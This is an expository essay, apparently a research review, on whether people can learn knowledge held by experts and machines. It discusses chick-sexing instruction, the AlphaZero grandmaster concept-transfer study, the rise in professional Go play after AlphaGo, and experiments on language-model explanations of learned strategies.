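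For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) first watched Heimer Carlson work. He had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They then gave him 18 photographs of chicks' genitals and asked him to circle the important part of each. They compared the circled areas themselves and noticed that a bead there usually bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

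They then wrote one page of instructions on where to find the bead and how to judge its shape. In males it looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while in females it looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. People with no experience classified the 18 photographs, spent about a minute on the instructions, and then classified the photographs again in a different order. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years' experience, took the same test.

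| | Correct on the 18 photographs | Expected score if each type were as common as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice does not explain the improvement, since novices who took the test twice without instructions fell from 59% to 54%. After the instructions, the novices also tended to have trouble with the same photographs as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual photographs rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the novices were now relying on much the same feature as the professionals.

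But the result does not mean that anyone can become a professional in a minute. The photographs deliberately included rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had ever seen such pictures. With a live chick, professionals can vary their finger pressure and watch how the bead changes. The instructions also did not cover how to open the vent without hurting the chick, which is a separate skill.

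The remaining errors would also be costly. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who was right 99% of the time earned $6.40 per 1,000 chicks. At 90%, roughly the novices' expected score after the instructions, a sexer would have owed the hatchery $26. The professionals said they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. They had spent most of that time learning rare types, some of which do not show the usual difference in shape.

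The design also has weaknesses. Participants were not randomly assigned, because the instructed group attended one university and the control group another. Biederman and Shiffrar tested their rule on the same photographs they had derived it from, so it might work less well on new ones. The novices could not have memorised the right answers, because nobody told them the answers between the tests.

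The experiment shows that an expert's tacit knowledge can be easy to teach once somebody puts it into words. The rule covers most chicks, and the rare types are closer to a list of exceptions. This fits the view that how easily knowledge can be taught depends on its form. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that even the exceptions would be easier to learn from photographs, because trainees would not have to wait for each type to turn up among thousands of live chicks.

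Horsey argues that the main obstacle in such cases is knowing what to attend to. People learn to recognise dogs and chairs without instruction because they naturally attend to the right features. But people had kept poultry for thousands of years before someone in Japan noticed the relevant feature of a chick in the 1920s. A beginner can use the feature as soon as someone points it out, but slowly and consciously until practice makes the judgment fast and automatic.

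### Whether the failures grow with the gap

Experts' misjudgments of novices probably grow with the gap in knowledge between them. Hinds found larger errors among people with more experience, and Tullis and Feder slightly increased people's errors by teaching them the answers. This is one reason why, as Paul reports, someone with intermediate knowledge can help a beginner more than an expert can. Researchers have also tested this possibility with small AI models taught by large ones. However, teachers can reduce their misjudgments by testing their pupils, whatever the size of the gap.

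When the gap between expert and learner is narrow, learners may not notice that they have failed to understand. In one experiment, native Italian speakers overestimated their understanding more when listening to Spanish, which resembles Italian, than when listening to a dialect of Chinese. Similarly, a physics student might leave a chemistry lecture with more false confidence than a lecture on a completely unfamiliar subject.

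It is less clear whether experts leave out more as their expertise grows. If omissions happen because practice makes a skill automatic, a surgeon with 30 years' experience should leave out more than one with five. The surgical studies did not test this, because they compared methods of questioning, not surgeons at different levels. Levari and colleagues compared performers at different levels and found no decline in the quality of their advice as skill increased. Either way, careful interviewing recovers much of what experts leave out.

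Abstract language is a problem mainly when the learner knows nothing to relate it to. The novices in the wiring experiment evidently made some use of the experts' concepts, because they did better on the second task. Someone who did not know what a circuit was might have learned nothing from the same explanations. Abstract explanations should therefore be less effective for learners who know less, unless the teacher first supplies the missing concepts.

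The evidence suggests that poor teaching methods are a large part of the problem, at least when people teach other people. The chick sexers are the clearest case, because their years of experience did not make the rule harder to teach once someone else had found it.

### Human experts as a stand-in for machines

Human experts and novices have much the same senses, memory and language, and differ mostly in knowledge and practice. These experiments therefore cannot show what happens when a teacher can hold far more in mind than the learner ever could. They are a better guide to mistakes that any teacher can make, such as explaining something without checking whether the learner has understood it.

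Machines may make such mistakes for different reasons. Unlike a programmer, a language model has no past as a beginner to recall. But its training data may include millions of beginners' questions and errors, the kind of clues that Tullis and Feder's students lacked. A model can also answer thousands of questions about its own decisions, far more than anyone could ask a surgeon. Its explanations may be inaccurate, though, as experts' accounts of their own skills often are.

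Method also seems to matter when machines do the explaining. In the 2025 trial of *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, a language model explained the learned programs less effectively than human experts did.

The comparison is weakest where the knowledge depends on something people cannot perceive or keep in mind. Biederman and Shiffrar found the rule for sexing chicks because they could see the difference in the areas Carlson had circled. If a machine's judgment depended on a slight pattern across thousands of measurements, an interviewer might not see the pattern even if the machine identified every measurement.

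## The AlphaZero experiment with chess grandmasters

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without human games, and became far stronger than any person. It outputs moves and evaluations but no reasons, so researchers can't interview it as they would a human expert. Schut and colleagues searched inside the program for concepts it had learned, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players using only examples. They released a preprint in 2023, and PNAS published a revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), which adds the raw scores and several cautions.

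All four players did better on new puzzles after the lesson, but it is less clear that learning AlphaZero's concepts was the reason.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network processes a position through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. The network then outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

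The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, starts from the position on the board and follows one move after another until it reaches a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its estimates for all the moves that led there. It repeats this many times. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

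Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it then took this move, and c is a constant.

Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. The search has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 50%. It has tried move B only four times, with an average value of 0.05 and a policy probability of 10%. A scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16, and B scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. So the search tries B next, even though B seems slightly worse so far. This is how AlphaZero sometimes discovers that an unlikely move is the best one.

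The search produces one line of play that the program selects and many that it rejects. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts by contrasting the selected line with the rejected ones.

### Finding a concept without a name for it

Before he worked on the grandmaster study, Tom McGrath and others found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that they could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people have no words for, or they may store familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

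Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that nobody had labelled. They assumed that AlphaZero stores each concept as a direction in one of its layers, meaning a list of weights v with one weight for each activation. Multiplying every activation in a position by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. To find v, they solved this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

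Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the list t moves into a rejected line, and T is the number of moves compared. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on few activations.

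A list of zeros satisfies these constraints as written, so a working version needs another condition, such as a minimum difference between the two scores. Suppose the minimum is 1 and the layer has only three activations. At one step the preferred line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (0, 4, 1), and at the next by (1, 2, 0). The smallest solution is v = (0, ½, 0), which gives score differences of 2 and 1 and attributes AlphaZero's preference entirely to the second activation.

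A single rejected line leaves many possible explanations for AlphaZero's preference, so the researchers added rejected lines that branched off from the preferred one at later moves. They reversed the inequality for cases where AlphaZero might prefer a line because it prevents something. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary. The post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* points out that Collin Burns and colleagues had used a related method to find directions that correlate with truth in a language model.

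The researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in its training by choosing positions from its games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They decided which layers to search by comparing how the network represented positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, near the end of the network, the representations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. In layer 23, which contributes to the policy, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. A greater variety of positions does not explain the difference, since the board positions varied slightly less in AlphaZero's games, but the extra directions may not be useful.

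### Testing concepts on a weaker network

The method produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that fitted only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the candidates they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero.

For each candidate concept, they collected "prototypes", positions in which the preferred line satisfied the concept's constraints. They then chose a student from the versions of AlphaZero saved during training, taking the latest one whose best move matched the final version's in fewer than 20% of these positions. The student could play chess but apparently hadn't learned the concept. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

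Students that had studied a concept's prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than students that had studied random positions. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that self-play would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations to reach. But these students also improved more than the others on random test positions, so part of the benefit may have come from the prototypes being good training material in general.

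This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The PNAS paper attributes this to the rule that the student must start with less than 20% agreement, so the figure does not show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

The researchers then removed concepts that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's could. They extracted the k main directions in the activations from human games, h₁ to hₖ, and the k main directions from AlphaZero's games, a₁ to aₖ. They tried to rebuild each concept from each set and compared the errors:

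novelty = min over β of ‖v − Σβᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σγᵢaᵢ‖²

β and γ are the amounts of each direction that give the closest match. A positive result means AlphaZero's games explain the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if the result was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

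Novelty in this sense is a property of games, which don't show everything players know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely play it because it is risky or hard to calculate. Schut and colleagues accept that a discovered concept may be closely related to familiar ones, but argue that it can still be new in how it applies to particular positions.

### What the grandmasters did

The four participants were current or former world champions of various kinds. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

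Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept in the first test. No two players had the same set. The experiment had three phases, which the players completed at home:

- They spent about two hours on the first set of puzzles, choosing a move for each and explaining their thinking.
- They spent about an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, including its main line and a few important alternatives.
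- They spent about two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts, without help.

Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random between the two tests. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept. A player with twelve puzzles had about five minutes to study each solution. Players scored a point for choosing AlphaZero's move, unless their reasoning was wrong.

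| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gave only percentages. Its figures for the fourth player, 38% and 44%, fit scores of 6 and 7 out of 16, and reconstructing the scores from all the percentages gives totals of 13 and 24 out of 52. The PNAS table lists 15 puzzles in that player's second test, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits 16 puzzles, and a difference of one puzzle has little effect on the total.

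### How much the scores can show

The 103 answers are not independent, because they come from only four players and 13 concepts. If they were independent, a difference as large as the one between 25% and 47% would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 4 to 40 percentage points. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in sixteen.

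Individual scores are even less reliable. Someone who learned nothing and had a one-in-three chance of solving any puzzle would still score at least three points higher on a second set of twelve about 14% of the time. The second grandmaster improved by three points. The first grandmaster's rise from zero to five is harder to attribute to chance, though less so because it is the largest of four results.

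Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12, which would be very strong evidence of a gain. But that standard error is inconsistent with their breakdown, because thirteen whole-number changes that follow this pattern and add up to 11 cannot have a standard error below about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain would still be statistically significant, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

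The evidence therefore suggests that the grandmasters did improve, though it is uncertain by how much. In the PNAS version, Schut and colleagues call the result only a "proof of concept" and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

A grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four on the best-documented concept. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3 for White, which brings a bishop to a good square and follows the usual advice to develop pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, which takes the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal. If Black then attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

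AlphaZero's bishop took two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one, but Black's pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7, which weakens the protection around Black's king. In AlphaZero's line, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the pawn that recaptured there. Black then moves the other knight to g4, which exposes the queen to a bishop. On move 13, White takes the knight with a pawn instead of saving the queen, lets the bishop capture the queen and then takes the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White has no immediate checkmate and goes on developing pieces, but stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

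Players have long known about provoking a weakness, but the researchers were surprised to see it combined with a sacrifice four moves later that works only because of the weakness. A second puzzle for the same concept also begins with a quiet move, 21.Qd2, which improves the queen's position and prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4. That pawn is next to White's own king, where players normally avoid moving pawns. The grandmaster who studied the idea called the first move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

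The concept that the two puzzles share is hard to define exactly. Schut and colleagues describe it as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces, though they say this description may be incomplete. They also measured how it relates to named concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing material. A player given only this description would probably not find 9.Bg5.

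The lesson therefore had to rely on examples, and learners can pick up a rule from examples only if they are able to think of it. Grandmasters know a great many patterns and can notice a resemblance that they could not put into words. A beginner shown the same four solutions might not see what they have in common.

### Valuing space above material

The preprint also describes a concept that the grandmasters did not learn, in which AlphaZero values space above material. Material is the total worth of a player's pieces, and space is the area of the board where those pieces can move freely, usually behind the player's own advanced pawns. Strong players understand both and know that one can sometimes make up for the other.

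The difficulty may be in judging how much space is worth a pawn or a piece in a particular position. A player who always followed a short rule such as "prefer space to material" would lose most games. The learner has to learn to weigh space against material, and a few examples show only that space was worth more in those positions.

More broadly, Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas usually matter in which kinds of position, and that AlphaZero has formed its own associations. It puts less emphasis on material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. In another of their examples, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook to press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the opposite side. This plan relieves the pressure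 on Black and takes many moves, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Still, one player's failure on a few puzzles cannot show that a concept is unteachable. The concept behind 9.Bg5 also involves space and giving up material, and a grandmaster appeared to learn some of that. The cause of the failure could have been the concept, the player, the choice of puzzles or the shortage of time.

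### Whether they learned the concepts

The experiment's most serious weakness is that it had no control group. By the second test, the players had practised on a dozen or more difficult puzzles and had seen how AlphaZero solved them. They might have improved as much after studying random positions from its games. The researchers made this comparison for the student networks but not for the grandmasters.

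In the PNAS version, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves, but reply that players of this standard routinely look for such moves anyway. This is reasonable, but priming is a more serious problem here than in ordinary chess because the researchers chose positions in which even a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move. A player who noticed that the natural move was usually wrong could have gained points just by distrusting it. Marking answers wrong for bad reasoning would catch some lucky choices, but not a player who rejected the obvious move and then found the right one by ordinary calculation. Mixing in puzzles where the natural move is best would help detect this, because a player who had only become more suspicious would do worse on them.

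*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different objection, that grandmasters may already know the ideas. It suggests that people often spot an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move several moves later. In the 9.Bg5 puzzle, a player could easily think of provoking the pawn and still not see that the queen sacrifice works. If so, AlphaZero's advantage over the players was in calculation, which lessons cannot teach.

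This could explain why the grandmasters failed at first, but it doesn't easily explain why they improved, since nobody learns to calculate much faster in an hour. The lesson may have taught them which lines to examine in their limited time. They would then have learned something useful, even if they already knew every idea involved.

The scoring also measures agreement with AlphaZero, which is not quite the same as playing well. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its move is usually a good standard, but another move may sometimes be nearly as good, and a player who chose it scored zero. A second strong engine could measure how much each answer improved or damaged the player's position. The study did not follow the players into later games, so it cannot show whether they kept what they had learned or could recognise when to use it without being told that a position contains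 a hidden idea.

The players' comments are weaker evidence than their scores. They called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These remarks show that they could recognise a solution's merit after seeing it, but they still missed 27 of the 51 new puzzles after the lesson.

The results also don't show what ordinary players could learn. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they thought only people who already knew nearly everything else about chess could grasp new chess knowledge. They expect that other players might need a different kind of teaching. So the study tests teaching across a wide gap in chess strength, but with learners who were as well prepared as possible.

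A stronger experiment would randomly assign players to study either a concept's prototypes or random positions from AlphaZero's games. If half of the gain in the original study came from practice and priming, the control group would reach 36% and the concept group 47%. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 310 answers from each group. At twelve puzzles per player, each group would need at least 26 players, and more to allow for differences between them. There are enough grandmasters for a study of this size, but it could not be limited to world champions.

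### Putting an engine's ideas into words

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with other players. Several studies from 2026 instead tried to supply the verbal explanations it left out.

In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used language models to describe a chess engine's strategy for particular puzzles. They tested 30 university students, many of them weak players, on puzzles from a children's chess book. Students sometimes had no help, sometimes the book's explanation, and sometimes an explanation that a model wrote from the engine's analysis. The researchers scored the students by the engine's estimate of their chance of winning from the final position.

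| Help the students had | Against the engine's top reply | Against the hardest of three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| The book's explanation | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| The model's explanation | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Perfect play, for comparison | 0.72 | 0.72 |

For the last column, the researchers tried up to three good replies at each turn and continued with the one the student handled worst. The model's explanations were at least as helpful as the book's when the opponent played as expected, and perhaps slightly less helpful when the opponent did not. Even students rated 800 or below, who are close to beginners, gained from the model's explanations, so the enormous gap in strength between the engine and the player did not make them useless.

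But the students had an explanation of the puzzle they were solving. They showed that they could follow it, and the study did not test them afterwards on new puzzles without help. Its results also give some reason to doubt that naming a concept is enough. OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.62 without keywords and 0.61 when Cui and colleagues gave it only the keywords for a puzzle, such as the names of tactics. A description of the engine's strategy raised its score to 0.81. Keywords helped a weaker model more, raising its score from 0.20 to 0.32, but a description of the strategy raised it to 0.58.

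A verbal explanation can also sound general but apply to almost nothing. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why one move was better than another by naming features of the resulting positions. They turned each feature into a small program that returned yes or no, then tested it on positions the model had not seen. Some of these closely resembled the good positions, but the player had since squandered the advantage. They scored each feature by its accuracy on the type of position where it was least accurate.

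Anthropic's model Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly. One of its explanations depended on White's queen standing on d1 and Black's on a5, which was true of the examples but had nothing to do with who was winning. Press and Golubev then had the model propose features one at a time, test them on 200,000 positions from real games, and keep those that were more common in winning positions. When the model chose its explanations from these features, its score rose to 29.6%. Researchers could check descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts the same way before asking anyone to learn from them.

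Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the improved ones in 60% of 232 choices. The 95% interval ran from 49% to 71%, so they may have had no preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a language model directly to the internal layers of a strong chess network. They first trained the model to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a given square. The model then repeatedly wrote explanations of the positions that its best moves led to, combined them into an explanation of the original position, and trained on the result. Over seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess. The resulting system, QUEEN, can explain the moves it chooses.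 Bhaskar and colleagues judged the explanations by the strength of the recommended moves, performance on puzzles and how other language models rated them, but did not test whether reading them made people better at chess.

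## Whether people learn and pass on strategies found by machines

Four grandmasters are too few to show whether a machine's ideas can spread among people, but the game of Go offers a much larger record. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and within about a year developers had released other programs stronger than any person.

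### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seemed to have learned most from AI. For every move, they had a superhuman program called KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each. They then calculated:

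decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player's decision scores 97%.

Move quality changed little between 1950 and 2016, which surprised the researchers, and then rose sharply. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points on average, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who gained 0.6 points on each of them, against an equal opponent who had not improved, would by move 60 have about a 68% chance of winning instead of 50%.

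Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their data. This point should come later as the record of past games grows, and for decades it did, but after AlphaGo it began to come earlier. *AI makes humans better*, a news report on the research, gives the share of games containing innovative strategies as 62% in 2016 and 88% in 2018.

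The new moves also became better. Before AlphaGo, the first move in a game that departed from earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar move. Such moves then improved by 1.11 points, which nearly closed the gap. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI improved people's play partly by encouraging them to try new moves. But only one move per game counts as novel, so these moves account directly for only about 3% of the total improvement. Novelty may also have helped indirectly, by leading to positions that players handled better, but the analysis does not test this.

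### Whether the players understood or memorised

Professionals might have improved simply by memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues looked for improvement in places where memory should not help:

- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60% also improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
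- Players' replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

They also added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the data, dated as if played just before AlphaGo's victory. The rise in novelty hardly changed, although many of the players' moves would have stopped counting as new if players had been copying whole sequences from such games.

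These tests are good evidence against memorisation of whole openings, but players can also memorise smaller patterns. A board may be new as a whole while one corner exactly matches a position the player has studied. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind on corner sequences found by AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. During training it rediscovered the standard sequences that people had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them for its own. Top players now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences and use them in competition. A player may also have memorised a move that KataGo ranks second, which would count as a departure from KataGo's first choice.

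There is no control group either, because professionals everywhere gained access to the programs at about the same time. AI is the most likely cause because the rise came suddenly after 66 nearly flat years. However, KataGo may somewhat overrate moves that resemble those of similar programs, which would exaggerate the improvement.

### A strategy that people almost never find

An experiment can show more clearly whether people learn a machine's strategy and pass it on. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) first designed a puzzle whose best strategy most people would avoid. The puzzle is a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 links. A player makes ten moves, and each link is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. The player can see where a link leads and how much it is worth only after reaching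 the node where it starts.

The 400-point links lie in a part of the network that players can reach only by accepting at least three losses of 50 points. Someone who always takes the best immediate reward can earn 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. Someone who accepts the losses at once can earn up to

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

The player has to commit early. With n moves left, a player can earn at most 400(n − 3) − 150 points by accepting the losses and at most 200n by avoiding them, so the losses are worthwhile only with at least seven moves left. A player who tries one or two losses and then turns back gains little from them, so cautious experimenting does not reveal the strategy.

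The machine was a small neural network that learned by trial and error. It estimated the value of each link as the immediate reward plus the slightly discounted value of the best next link. Over many attempts, its estimates therefore rose for the loss-making links that led to 400-point links. The machine found the short-sighted strategy first and later abandoned it. Its training covered 1,000 networks and took about five minutes.

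People in the first generation had about the same time but managed only six practice networks. They also explored less evenly than someone moving at random would. Their odds of following a path with three losses were about 30% of the odds under random movement.

### Five generations of learners

Brinkmann and colleagues placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were trained machines. The other half contained only people.

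From the second generation on, each participant practised on two networks, then saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves on a network, copied them and then tried the same network alone. After doing this four times, they solved four new networks without help, and the next generation learned from those solutions. The experiment tested transfer, with the new networks as held-out problems and the all-human populations as a control group.

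| Use of the best strategy after the first generation | Populations that began with machines | All-human populations |
|---|---|---|
| In every generation | 9 | 0 |
| In some generations only | 6 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 14 |

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy, and four others then learned it. Participants in the generation that could learn directly from machines scored 405 points more per network than their counterparts in the all-human populations. Three generations later, in the last generation, the advantage was 229 points (95% confidence interval 72 to 407). People therefore passed on the strategy after they could no longer learn it directly from machines, but the benefit appears to have shrunk.

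Participants also wrote down how they approached the task, but nobody passed these notes on. In the populations that began with machines, 30% to 50% of people in each generation described accepting losses on purpose. They had seen only moves, so they worked out the principle for themselves. In the all-human populations, almost nobody mentioned accepting losses, except in the one population where someone had discovered the strategy.

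### How a good strategy can disappear

About 87% of participants chose the highest-scoring teacher available to them. By the last generation, everyone in the mixed populations had a line of teachers that led back to a machine, but six of those populations still lost the strategy.

A strategy can be lost by chance when few players know it. Suppose only one of eight players in a generation knows the strategy, and each learner sees five of the eight at random. If everyone who sees that player chooses to learn from them, and 40% of those learners succeed, each learner has a 25% chance of acquiring the strategy. The chance that all eight learners fail is then 0.75⁸, or about 10%. If the strategy is harder and only 10% succeed, the chance of losing it in one generation rises to about 60%.

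Brinkmann and colleagues studied the same problem by simulating 20 generations of 20 people, adding five machines at the start. Each simulated person made ten attempts to find one of two strategies and devoted only 1% of them to the better one. If such an attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times, a person has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the better strategy. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts and splits them evenly between the two has about a 39% chance. The machines' discoveries lasted only when learners could acquire them fairly reliably and tell from the scores that they were better. When scores were noisy, or learners paid less attention to them, the better strategy died out. These results follow from the programmers' assumptions about learners, so they clarify the conditions for success but don't show how often real people meet them.

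The researchers' pilot experiments are more informative about real people. In some versions of the task, participants found the best strategy without machines. In others, the strategy required such a long and exact sequence of moves that they could not learn it or pass it on. The researchers adjusted the task until the final version fell between these extremes. The experiment therefore shows that people can preserve a strategy they would almost never find themselves, but not how many machine discoveries are of this kind.

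The machine's advantage was also narrow. Its network had layers of only 15 units, and it beat people because it could practise on 1,000 puzzles in five minutes. Its strategy, taking the losses first, can be stated in one sentence. A reasoner whose best ideas can't be stated so briefly would be a harder test of whether people can learn from machines.

### Explanations that did not teach

The machines in that experiment taught only by example. The 2025 trial in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether explanations written by language models would help people learn a strategy and apply it to other kinds of problem. Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. They could tell which group of gates contained the fault by supplying power at a chosen point and seeing whether a bulb lit.

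The best first test divides the possible faults as evenly as it can. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives 1 bit of information. A test that separates one gate from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits, because it will usually leave seven suspects. The researchers scored each choice this way, then rescaled the scores so that the best available test always earned 1.

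The analysis included 144 participants, who all had three lessons on circuits with visual feedback on their answers. During the lessons, 40 people studied without explanations, 62 read explanations from language models and 42 read short explanations by experts. The test had five questions on circuits, five on finding a blockage in a system of water pipes and five on finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three types of question. In an ordered list, for example, the most informative place to look first is the middle.

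The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The experts' explanations showed an advantage only when the researchers looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this subgroup, people who read the experts' explanations scored 1.08 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who studied alone, and 0.97 higher than those who read the models' explanations.

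This result needs caution because the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance. When they divided the subgroup further, the experts' explanations seemed to help slow readers with lists and quick readers with the harder pipe questions. Because the advantage appeared in opposite groups for the two tasks, it may be partly luck. The trial was also small enough to have missed a benefit of half a standard deviation, so it does not prove that the models' explanations were useless.

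Other models nevertheless gave the models' explanations very high scores. Two coding models described the strategy a program had learned, another model combined their descriptions, and a panel of models scored the results. The panel rated this method above fixed templates from earlier studies, even though explanations from those templates had successfully taught people. Its scoring instructions rewarded depth, creativity and detail, whereas the experts wrote briefly and concentrated on the rule for choosing a test.

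The researchers think the longer explanations demanded more effort than they saved, which would put them outside the cognitive window. This is plausible, but the two kinds of explanation differed in more than length. A direct test would be to cut a model's explanation to the length of an expert's and see whether people learned more from it. Some explanations that the panel scored highly were also inaccurate because they ignored the structure of the circuit, and the researchers had to reject them by hand. The models were from early 2025 or earlier, so current ones may explain better, but a high score from another model would still be poor evidence of that.

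The chess puzzle study by Cui and colleagues gives another reason not to rely on models as stand-ins for learners. Against the hardest replies, the students did slightly better with the children's chess book than with a model's explanations, but OpenAI's o3 did slightly better with the model's explanations (0.62 against 0.59).

### Strong players that explain their moves

Until recently, a program that could explain a game in words usually played it badly. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) describe LoGos, a language model that plays Go at about the level of a professional and reasons in words before each move. They first trained it on millions of positions with KataGo's analysis, on human commentary, and on examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming. They then rewarded it for choosing good moves and accurately estimating the chance of winning.

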